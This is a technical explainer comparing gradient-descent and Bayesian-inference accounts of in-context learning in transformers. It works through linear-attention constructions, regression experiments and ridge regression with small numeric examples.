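# Gradient descent and Bayesian inference as explanations of in-context learning in transformers

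## What in-context learning is, and what each account claims

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Training sets its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt alone, without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt contains a few inputs with their outputs, then one more input, the model will often produce the matching output. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, trace the term to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on the language model GPT-3.

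Two explanations recur in the literature for how a network can learn from examples in its prompt even though its weights are fixed. The gradient-descent account is that processing the prompt amounts to fitting a small model to the examples by gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks. The Bayesian account is that the network infers which of the tasks behind its training data probably produced the examples, and predicts accordingly. Whether the two accounts are rivals, as people often present them, depends on exactly what each one claims.

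*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". The first two lines are the prompt examples, and the third is the query. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Without the examples, "a physicist" would be at least as good a continuation, so the examples must narrow the task to naming a nationality.

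Nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in a web-sized pile of text, so there is no exact right answer to compare with the model's output on such prompts. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by using regression instead of language. Each of their prompts lists inputs, each followed by a function's value at that input, and ends with an input whose value is missing. They drew a new random linear function of 20 variables for every prompt and trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on these prompts alone. Given 40 examples of a function that was not in its training data, the model had an error of 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. Memorizing the training functions can't explain this result, because there were some 32 million of them and picking the best one for each new prompt would still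 have left an error of around 0.2.

Most of what follows uses a much smaller regression prompt. Its examples are the input-output pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and its query is the input 3. The outputs come from a line through the origin plus noise, y = wx + noise, and the task is to predict y at the query without knowing w. No single w fits both examples exactly, because the first requires a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 1.5.

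### Attention, as far as it matters here

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one per token. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In regression experiments, a token is a vector that holds an input, an output, or both. Each layer of the network updates every token's vector in two steps. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. The prediction is the last layer's output at the query's position.

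An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a key, a value and a query vector. (The query vector is unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt.) To update token j, the layer takes the dot product of j's query vector with the key of each available token, which in a language model means j itself and the tokens before it. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to token j's vector. Most layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

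Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The update to token j is then, up to that last matrix,

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qⱼ),

a sum of values weighted by plain dot products. Language models in practice mostly keep the softmax, but theorists like the linear version, partly because it is easier to analyse and partly because a gradient step on a linear model turns out to have the same form.

The learned matrices are the same for every prompt, so anything the network picks up from the examples must be held in the activations, which are the temporary keys, values and token vectors computed from the prompt. Depth also limits the procedures a network can carry out, since a 12-layer network that uses one layer for each step can complete at most 12 steps.

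### The gradient-descent account is about a procedure

Gradient descent is a way of improving a model bit by bit. Pick a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits. Work out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as the weights change, and move the weights a little way downhill. The learning rate sets how far. For the small prompt, take the loss

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N = 2 is the number of examples. Its gradient is (1/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 that comes to −(1·2 + 2·3)/2 = −4. With a learning rate of 1/3, one step moves w from 0 to 4/3, and the prediction at the query is 3 × 4/3 = 4.0.

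The gradient descent account involves two separate gradient descents. Engineers run the first during training, and it changes the transformer's own weights. The second would happen within a single forward pass, with the transformer's weights frozen, and would change the weights w of a small model that exists only in the activations, called the implicit model. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, hypothesised that the network encodes this small model in its activations and trains it on the prompt examples as it processes them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed more specifically that the forward pass carries out gradient-based optimisation of a loss built from the examples in the prompt. They also expected their results on simple attention-only networks to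 explain only a limited part of what happens.

The gradient descent account is a claim about how the network reaches its prediction. It implies intermediate stages that an experimenter could look for, such as a partly fitted w in the middle layers. The account doesn't determine the prediction by itself, because the prediction also depends on the starting value of w, the learning rate, the loss and the number of steps. A defender of the account has to specify all of these before anyone can check it.

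### The Bayesian account is about an answer

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability for each possible task before any examples arrive. For the small prompt a task is a value of w, and the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the noise be normal as well, again with variance 1. Each example makes some values of w more plausible and others less so, and reweighting the prior accordingly gives the posterior. Its density is proportional to

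exp(−½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² − ½w²).

The peak of this curve is the w that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of w². That is ridge regression, which is least squares with a charge for large weights, and its solution is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1) = 8/6 = 4/3.

The posterior is a normal distribution, so its peak is also its mean. For other variances, the 1 in the denominator becomes the noise variance divided by the prior variance, the form that Akyürek and colleagues use. Noisier data or a narrower prior moves w closer to zero.

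A Bayesian predicts by averaging the predictions of every w, weighted by each w's posterior probability, rather than choosing a single w. The result is called the posterior predictive distribution. In this example, it is a normal distribution for the missing output with mean 4.0 and variance 2.5. Noise accounts for 1 of that variance, and uncertainty about w accounts for the other 1.5.

The Bayesian answer depends on the prior. Suppose training had used only two slopes, w = 1 and w = 2, equally often. Given the examples, the posterior probability of w = 2 is then about 62%, and the posterior predictive mean is about 4.87. This answer and the earlier one are both correct Bayesian answers to the same prompt, so a claim that a model is Bayesian is incomplete unless it specifies the prior.

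Why would a network trained by gradient descent on prediction errors end up doing anything of the sort? The argument is short. Write t for the task, c for the whole prompt including the query, and y for the output. Training draws a task, then a prompt and an output from that task, and charges the model −log q(y | c), where q(y | c) is the probability the model gave to the output that actually occurred. This is log loss, and next-word prediction uses it too. Now gather all the training cases with the same prompt c. Outputs occur among them with probability p(y | c), so the average charge, summing over y, is

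−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can change. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the best possible model has q(y | c) = p(y | c). And since some task lies behind every prompt,

p(y | c) = Σₜ p(y | c, t) p(t | c),

which is the posterior predictive, with the task distribution as the prior.

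For squared error the same move works with one line of algebra. If the model outputs a single number a, its expected error given the prompt is

E[(y − a)² | c] = Var(y | c) + (a − E[y | c])²,

and the best a is the posterior mean. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build their theory on this split, measuring error against the noise-free output. They call the avoidable part the Bayes gap and the unavoidable part the posterior variance. On the small prompt the posterior variance is 1.5. Someone who used ordinary least squares would get w = 8/5 = 1.6, predict 4.8, and pay a Bayes gap of (4.8 − 4.0)² = 0.64 on top.

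None of this depends on the network being a transformer. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made the log-loss argument before GPT-3 existed, for any network that adapts through its internal state. They wrote only that such systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) put the argument into practice by training transformers on artificial datasets from a prior for which they could calculate the exact posterior predictive. The networks' predictions were nearly indistinguishable from it.

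The argument describes an ideal, and real models can fall short of it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give four reasons: the network may be too limited, the data too few, the optimisation poor, or the prompt unlike anything in training. The last applies to language models because few-shot prompts are rare text. Xie and colleagues point out that an ordinary biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Training minimises an average loss, so a model can predict badly on rare prompts while barely raising that average. The best predictor for natural text is still the true conditional distribution, but treating that distribution as a mixture of separate tasks is an assumption about language that the derivation doesn't justify.

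### One prompt cannot identify the algorithm

On the small prompt, ridge regression and one gradient step both predict 4.0, so a transformer output of 4.0 would fit either account. The two methods give different predictions on a second prompt with the same query and the examples (2, 4) and (2, 3).

| Rule | w from (1, 2), (2, 3) | Prediction | w from (2, 4), (2, 3) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
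| Least squares | 1.60 | 4.80 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Ridge regression (posterior mean) | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.56 | 4.67 |
| One gradient step from 0 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 2.33 | 7.00 |
| Two gradient steps from 0 | 1.56 | 4.67 | 1.56 | 4.67 |

The agreement follows from the formulas. With two examples and a learning rate of 1/3, one gradient step gives Σxᵢyᵢ/6, while ridge regression gives Σxᵢyᵢ/(Σxᵢ² + 1). These are equal whenever the squared inputs add up to 5, whatever the outputs are. An experimenter who kept the inputs at 1 and 2 and varied only the outputs could therefore never tell the two rules apart. The prompts have to vary in a way that makes the candidate rules give different answers. In the last row, two gradient steps miss the ridge answer on the first prompt but match it exactly on the second, so a match on one prompt doesn't show that two rules are the same.

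The contrast between the accounts also disappears for some choices of loss. If the loss includes the ridge penalty, repeated gradient steps bring w to 1.33 on the first prompt and 1.56 on the second. A network that worked this way would be running gradient descent and giving the Bayesian answer, so both accounts would be true of it.

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish kinds of explanation using David Marr's three levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the computational level as concerning what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations that approximate the solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. The same paper warns that behaviour resembling Bayesian inference does not by itself show that something like Bayes' rule is running inside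 the system. In Marr's terms, the Bayesian account, at least in its careful form, is computational and the gradient-descent account is algorithmic.

Some researchers therefore combine the two accounts. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, takes the posterior predictive as the target and treats the gradient-step reading as complementary. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a more specific hypothesis from earlier work, that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones get closer because they can take more steps. Combining the accounts fails when their predictions differ. A network that takes one plain gradient step on the second prompt predicts 7.0, while the posterior mean is 4.67, and treating the accounts as different levels of explanation does not remove that difference.

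In-context learning is also commonly divided by whether the task is new to the model. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish skill recognition, where the model selects a task it met in training, from skill learning, where it fits a new one. They treat the Bayesian framework as representative of recognition, but Bayesian inference can also fit new tasks. In the small prompt, the posterior mean of 4/3 under the normal prior may be a slope that never appeared in training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, accordingly describe both behaviours as posterior predictives that differ only in their priors.

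### Four claims that often travel together

The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that a transformer implements a learning algorithm can mean that some setting of its weights would make it do so, which can be proved mathematically. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out one gradient step on one example if the size of its vectors grows in proportion to the number of input variables. They also proved that a transformer can update a ridge regression solution with one new example if the vectors grow with the square of that number. Because the same architecture can do both, these proofs don't show which algorithm, if either, a trained transformer uses.

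A stronger claim is that training on the task finds such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues separate this claim from the weaker one in their section headings, one on what linear attention "can" emulate and the next on what trained transformers "do" mimic. They note that nobody had shown that training produces the construction of Akyürek and colleagues, and they offer a simpler one that they can compare directly with trained weights.

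The claim most readers care about is that ordinary pretraining on text produces the same mechanism. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that papers start from weaker claims and end up making this one. The regression models were trained on sequences of input-output pairs from the same family of tasks they were later tested on, while language models were not. Model size is also a problem, since most of the regression studies used transformers with fewer than six layers, according to Mao and colleagues. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the Bayesian account, because Müller and colleagues trained on a prior they had chosen themselves, and Xie and colleagues proved their theorem for artificial documents with a known hidden structure.

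Finally, the sentence may mean only that the model's outputs match those of gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues measure this by the squared difference between two predictors, averaged over many random prompts, and they note that the measure doesn't reflect how either predictor computes its output. Such a match is therefore only initial evidence for the gradient-descent account, which also has to be tested by examining the network's internal computation. The Bayesian account, read as a claim about outputs, is just that they match the posterior predictive over a wide enough range of prompts.

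## A linear attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent

The gradient-descent account is easiest to check in a network small enough for a researcher to read its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues used a single linear attention layer with one head. They worked out by hand a set of weights that makes the layer perform one gradient step. Then they trained the same layer from random weights on regression prompts and compared the trained layer with the hand-constructed one.

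### From a weight change to an attention layer

Each prompt example becomes one token (x, y), with the input and the output side by side in the same vector. The loss is the one from the small prompt, now with a vector of inputs:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One gradient step from starting weights w₀ with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Gradient descent changes weights, but an attention layer can only change tokens. The derivation therefore moves the change from the weights to the targets. After the step the loss is

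L(w₀ + Δw) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ))².

So keeping the old weights and subtracting Δw·xᵢ from each target gives exactly the same loss as changing the weights. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls this view unnatural to work with, and nobody would fit a line that way by hand. But it turns learning into an edit of the data, and an attention layer can make that edit. The amount to add to the y-entry of token j is

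−Δw·xⱼ = (η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ),

which is a sum of numbers weighted by dot products, the form of linear attention. The matrices follow directly (I is an identity matrix, and semicolons separate rows):

| Matrix | Entries | Result for a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key | [I 0; 0 0] | (x, 0) |
| Query | [I 0; 0 0] | (x, 0) |
| Value | [0 0; w₀ −1] | (0, w₀·x − y) |
| Projection | (η/N) I | multiplies the sum by η/N |

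The value is the error of the starting weights w₀ on that example. Since w₀ is the same for every example, the contributions add up to one full-batch step rather than a series of small single-example steps. *Learning without training* (2025) reaches the same full-batch step by treating the context as an implicit change to a layer's weights, and presents this as an existence proof.

The layer subtracts Δw·x from the y-entry of every token. The derivation requires this for the examples, but the query's prediction should increase by Δw·x. The query's y-entry therefore starts at −w₀·x, and the layer changes it to −(w₀ + Δw)·x. Multiplying by −1 at read-out gives the prediction after one step, and a transformer's final projection matrix can do this multiplication.

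Experimenters set the query's y-entry to 0 because they have no output to put there. This is correct only if w₀ = 0, so the usual construction assumes that the implicit model's weights start at zero.

### The small prompt, layer by layer

With w₀ = 0, a learning rate of 1/3 and two examples, the projection multiplies by 1/6. The example tokens are (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the query token is (3, 0). The examples have values −2 and −3, and their dot products with the query are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6. Multiplying each value by its dot product and adding the results gives −6 − 18 = −24, which the projection scales to −4. A second, identical layer repeats the calculation on the updated tokens.

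| Token | x | y-entry at the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Second example | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| Query | 3 | 0 | −4.00 | −4.67 |

Flipping the sign gives predictions of 4.00 and 4.67, the same as one and two gradient steps in the earlier table. The y-entries of the examples are now residuals, each output minus the fitted line's current prediction. The loss falls from 3.25 to 0.14 and then to 0.052, close to the best possible line's loss of 0.05.

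An experimenter has to recover the slope, w = 4/3, by varying the query's input and measuring how fast the output changes, because no token stores it. Searching the activations for w would turn up only residuals and a running prediction.

The query must also not serve as an example. This makes no difference in the first layer, where the query's y-entry is 0 and so is its value. In the second layer its y-entry is −4, so its value would be 4, and it would add 4 × 9/6 = 6 to its own y-entry. The prediction would then be −1.33 instead of 4.67. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore exclude the query from the keys and values, as does most later theoretical work.

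### What training finds

For the training experiment, von Oswald and colleagues drew a new weight vector from a standard normal distribution for every prompt. Each prompt had 10 examples with 10 input dimensions. They drew every input entry uniformly between −1 and 1 and added no noise to the outputs. They trained the layer on batches of 2,048 new tasks to minimise the squared error at the query. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose only free parameter is the learning rate, and picked the rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks.

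They then compared the two layers on 10,000 validation tasks. The layers had identical losses and made nearly identical predictions. They also compared the layers' sensitivities, the rate at which each prediction changes with the query's input. A linear attention layer's prediction is linear in that input, so its sensitivity is the weight vector of the implicit model. The two layers' weight vectors had almost the same direction and length.

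The next check compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. The layer's output depends only on two matrix products, key with query and projection with value, and multiplying one product by a number while dividing the other by the same number does not change the output. After correcting for this scale, the trained products looked like the constructed ones on visual inspection. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. Averaging two networks that solve a task in different ways usually gives a poor network, so this is good evidence that training had found the construction.

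The other two checks tested the layer outside its training conditions. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the trained layer got worse at the same rate as gradient descent. When the layer and gradient descent each applied their updates repeatedly, both soon diverged. With each update scaled down to three quarters of its size, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

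These checks are not fully independent. For given weights, a linear attention layer's output is a fixed polynomial in its tokens, so two layers with the same weights must behave the same on every input, inside or outside the training range. The comparison of weights is therefore the main evidence, and the other checks confirm that the small remaining differences in weights do not produce large differences in output.

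With some random seeds, the training loss stayed flat for a long time before it dropped suddenly. Adding a second attention head removed this problem. A layer trained repeatedly on the same small set of tasks failed to align with gradient descent, but the alignment became almost perfect with more than about 2,000 tasks.

### Why one step is the best such a layer can do

Theorists can analyse this layer exactly, and they still use it. For example, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a single linear attention layer on the same kind of regression. In mid-2023, three groups independently explained why training leads the layer to perform a gradient step.

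Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assumed standard normal inputs and task weights, plus normal noise. Under those assumptions they proved that every setting of the weights with the lowest possible training loss makes the layer output

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

where x is the query's input. This is one gradient step from zero, with η absorbing the division by N.

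The proof begins with the Bayesian answer. Write u for the weight vector that the layer in effect applies to the query. The training loss then equals

constant + E‖u − w_ridge‖²,

where w_ridge is the ridge regression solution, the posterior mean. So training pushes the layer towards the posterior mean. It cannot get there, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the examples, and the layer can only multiply and add. The second half of the proof finds the closest point it can reach. Inputs and weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and outputs are equally likely to be positive or negative. Because of these symmetries most terms average to zero, and what remains is the same loss with Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, times a constant, in place of w_ridge.

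Suppose the prior is standard normal and the noise has unit variance, as before, and the inputs are also standard normal. The best constant for two examples is then 1/5. On the small prompt, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the best layer predicts 3 × 8/5 = 4.8, while the posterior mean is 4.0. On (2, 4) and (2, 3), it predicts 8.4, while the posterior mean is 4.67. The predictions differ because the layer multiplies Σxᵢyᵢ by 1/5 for every prompt, while ridge regression adjusts its factor to the inputs. Averaged over prompts, the squared error in the slope is 0.60 for the layer and 0.46 for ridge regression, compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

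In this setting, both accounts are partly right. The training loss is lowest when the model predicts the posterior mean, and a gradient step is the closest approximation to it that one linear attention layer can compute. But the layer's predictions still differ from the Bayesian ones, and more training would not remove the difference.

Training might never reach the best setting of the weights, because the loss is not convex and the optimiser could get stuck. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches the global minimum when outputs are noiseless and the supply of tasks is unlimited. The proof requires a particular kind of small starting weights and does not cover other starting points.

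Their error formula also gives the trained layer's squared error in the experiment above, which is 52% of the variance of the outputs with 10 dimensions, 10 examples and standard normal inputs. Least squares would make no error, because 10 noiseless examples are enough to determine 10 unknown weights. Longer prompts at test time reduce the layer's error only up to a point, because the prompt length in training fixes the learning rate. A layer trained on 10 examples in 10 dimensions and then given an infinitely long prompt would still predict with the true weights divided by 2.1.

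Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear tasks with nonlinear ones, such as random neural networks of any depth. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, with at most a different learning rate. The result holds for function families with the same symmetries under rotation and change of sign. A gradient step found inside a layer is therefore weak evidence about the layer's training tasks, because the architecture allows hardly anything else.

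### Inputs that vary more in some directions than others

The clean result depends on isotropic inputs, which have the same spread in every direction. Suppose the first input coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. With many examples, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches (4w₁, w₂) instead of (w₁, w₂). No single learning rate can correct both entries, so a plain gradient step predicts badly no matter how long the prompt is.

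Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best single layer handles this with a preconditioner, a fixed matrix that rescales the gradient before the step. For a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, the scaling factor is

1 / (λ(n + 1)/n + S/n),

where n is the number of examples and S is the sum of the variances over all directions. With variances of 4 and 1 and very long prompts, the factors are 1/4 and 1, exactly the correction needed. With 10 examples they are about 0.20 and 0.63. The extra shrinkage comes mainly from the S/n term, and Ahn and colleagues compare it to regularisation that adapts to the sample size. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient flow converges to the same matrix. In Mahankali and colleagues' version the task weights have a matching covariance, and the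 preconditioner is simply the inverse of the input covariance times a learning rate.

Allowing a preconditioner makes "gradient descent" a broad term, because any rule that multiplies Σyᵢxᵢ by a fixed matrix counts as one preconditioned step from zero. The theorem is informative mainly because it specifies the matrix. That matrix is stored in the layer's weights and encodes the typical spread of the training inputs, so part of what looks like learning from the prompt was learned during training.

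That knowledge no longer applies when the input distribution changes. If every input in the prompt doubles, the correct answer doubles too, but the layer's output grows eightfold because it multiplies three quantities that each double. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single linear layer can handle new kinds of tasks and, on long enough prompts, new kinds of queries, but not a new input distribution. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this, although larger nonlinear transformers did better in their experiments. Ridge regression avoids the problem because it uses the inputs actually in the prompt. Changing the scale of the inputs therefore helps distinguish a single gradient step from the posterior mean.

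### When the tasks do not centre on zero

All of these results assume that the task weights average to zero. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; not the Xie of the 2021 Bayesian paper) drops that assumption. If the task weights in training average to some other value, the gradient step should start from that value, and the 0 entered for the query's unknown label is no longer a suitable starting guess.

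Suppose the slopes in the small prompt centre on 1.5, and w starts there. The first example then has a residual of 0.5 and the second has a residual of 0, so one step with learning rate 1/3 moves w to about 1.58, and the prediction is 4.75. The construction gives this prediction if the query's y-entry starts at −4.5. If it starts at 0, the same matrices produce only the correction of 0.25, without the initial prediction of 4.5. Training can find other weights that partly make up for this, but attention builds its output from the examples, and the missing term depends only on the query.

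Xie, Yuan and colleagues trained linear attention layers on noiseless prompts with 10 dimensions and 10 examples. When the task weights had a mean of zero, the layers matched one gradient step. With any other mean, they did worse than a gradient step that started from that mean, and the gap grew in proportion to the mean's squared length. Adding attention heads helped only up to 11, one more than the number of dimensions, as the researchers had proved. A trainable starting guess for the query, which added a single vector of weights to the layer, closed the gap.

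The gap should matter most for short prompts. With isotropic inputs and noiseless outputs, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches the true weights as examples accumulate, whatever the mean of those weights, so even a step from zero reaches zero error in the limit. This seems to conflict with a theorem from Xie, Yuan and colleagues, which states that for infinitely long prompts no setting of the layer's weights is a stationary point unless the mean is zero. A layer with no error is at a minimum of the loss, and so at a stationary point. The experiments with 10 examples are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

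The starting guess acts like the prior mean in Bayesian inference, since both determine the prediction before any examples arrive. A standard transformer can have one too, since a feed-forward network can supply it. Xie, Yuan and colleagues also added rough guesses to the prompts of two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the models' ratings of sentence similarity improved. But a useful hint would help under almost any theory of in-context learning, so this result is weak evidence for gradient descent.

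### Softmax, and inputs and outputs in separate tokens

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax attention head could not match a gradient step. For small dot products z, the exponential in the softmax is roughly 1 + z. The z term gives the gradient step, and the 1 adds an unwanted offset. A second head can subtract this offset, and the weights of trained two-head layers showed this cancellation. Two heads matched the gradient step much better than one, but not as well as the linear layer did.

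Softmax and linear attention differ less when prompts are very long. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, in the long-prompt limit, the output of a single softmax head points in the direction of one gradient step from zero on the average loss over all possible examples. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof to softmax attention in the same limit. Neither result covers prompts with only a few examples, where a gradient step and the posterior mean differ most.

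The construction also needs x and y to share a token, but in text they occupy different positions, as "Albert Einstein" and "German" do. In *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, Hagiwara (2025) argues that the special input format is needed because linear attention always multiplies three copies of the input together, and shows that adding bias matrices to the layer allows a more natural format.

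Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that an earlier layer could merge each input and its output into one token. If each token carries a code for its position, an attention head can match each position with the next and copy the next token's content into the current one. To test this, they trained a network with two attention layers on prompts in which inputs and outputs alternated as separate tokens. The network reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train as a single layer given merged tokens. Just before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token and no other. They concluded that the first layer copies neighbouring tokens and the second performs the gradient step.

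The first layer had to use softmax, because training failed with linear attention in both layers. Softmax can put nearly all its weight on one position, as copying requires. In a language model, a token has no access to the tokens after it, so the copying would have to change direction, with the output's token copying the input before it. The evidence for copying is indirect, because it rests on the timing of the two changes. A stronger test would block the copying in the trained network and measure whether the loss rises again.

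## Deeper transformers on linear regression: gradient descent, Newton's method or ridge regression

A stack of K linear attention layers can take K steps of gradient descent, one per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such stacks on noiseless regression prompts and compared them with K steps of plain gradient descent at tuned learning rates. The trained networks generally did better, so deeper networks do something beyond plain gradient descent. The main candidates are an improved gradient descent, Newton's method and ridge regression.

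All of these methods work from the same two summaries of the prompt examples,

S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and b = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

and the least squares solution is w = S⁻¹b. On the small prompt, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), S is 1 + 4 = 5 and b is 2 + 6 = 8, so w = 8/5 = 1.6. With more than one input variable, S is a matrix, and each of its eigenvalues measures how widely the inputs spread in one direction. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error in a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate divided by the number of examples. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the best single choice is α = 2/5, and every step then leaves 60% of the error in each direction. The larger the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which mathematicians call the condition number, the slower gradient descent gets.

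### Gradient descent that also changes the inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they named GD++ describes the deeper networks well. Their single-layer construction changes only the y-entries of the tokens. In GD++ each layer also changes the inputs, replacing every x with

x − γSx,

where γ is one extra number. The same attention head can do this, because Sx is again a sum of vectors weighted by dot products.

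This change evens out the inputs. An eigenvalue λ of S becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 1/7, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 both become 36/49, or about 0.73. One gradient step with α = 49/36 then removes all the remaining error in both directions. A looped network, which applies the same layer twice, could therefore solve this problem exactly with GD++. Two plain gradient steps with a shared learning rate would leave at least 36% of the error in one of the directions.

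That γ suits only those two eigenvalues, but a trained layer must use the same γ for every prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues measured eigenvalues from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 tasks in prompts with 25 examples, a ratio of about 80. The trained layer had γ = 0.099, which by the formula above cuts the ratio to about 16.

GD++ with one tuned learning rate and one tuned γ matched the loss of trained two-layer looped networks, including on rescaled prompts. Averaging the trained weights with the GD++ weights did not raise the loss, just as it had not for a single layer. To match five-layer networks with separate weights, GD++ needed a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. The match was then almost perfect, but it weakened far outside the training range, and averaging the weights raised the loss. The evidence that deeper networks implement GD++ therefore comes mostly from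 their outputs, while the evidence for a single layer also comes from its weights.

Ahn and colleagues studied the same stacks mathematically. If layers can change only the y-entries, L layers take L steps of gradient descent, each preconditioned by its own fixed matrix. For inputs with covariance Σ and task weights with covariance Σ⁻¹, they proved that the training loss flattens out around settings where every layer's matrix is a multiple of Σ⁻¹. When the layers could also change the inputs, the corresponding settings combined this preconditioner with the GD++ transformation. For isotropic inputs, these settings were exactly GD++.

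Ahn and colleagues showed that the loss can have several flat points, and a flat point need not be the lowest one. They identified the form of a best setting only for two layers, under extra restrictions on the weights. Their experiments fill part of this gap: when they trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs, the weights settled into the predicted form with a loss close to zero. The later layers took larger steps, which makes sense because the inputs are more even by then.

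### Ridge regression, and what changes with depth

A network can also solve ridge regression directly. This requires the inverse of S + ρI, where ρ is the size of the penalty, and Akyürek and colleagues built their ridge construction on the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse when one new example arrives. With one input variable, the formula replaces the current inverse P with

P − (Px)² / (1 + x²P).

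On the small prompt with ρ = 1, P starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 after the first example and 1/6 after the second. Multiplying 1/6 by b = 8 gives the ridge solution, 4/3, without any gradient step.

To find out which method trained networks resemble, Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers on regression problems with 8 input variables. Their best model had 16 layers. On noiseless prompts, its predictions were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples. With fewer than 8 examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one. For instance, given only x = (1, 1) and y = 2, any two weights that add up to 2 fit, and the shortest choice is (1, 1).

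The result fits both the Bayesian and the gradient descent accounts. The shortest solution is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior centred on zero as the noise shrinks to zero. Gradient descent from zero also reaches it, because each step changes w only by adding multiples of the inputs in the prompt. In the example, w can move only along the direction (1, 1).

Adding noise separates these methods better. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ² of the task weights. In every case, the ridge penalty that best fit the model's predictions was σ²/τ², the Bayesian value. Unpenalised gradient descent run to convergence would give the least-squares solution at any noise level, so this experiment rules it out as a description of the large models, but not gradient descent on a penalised loss or gradient descent that stops early.

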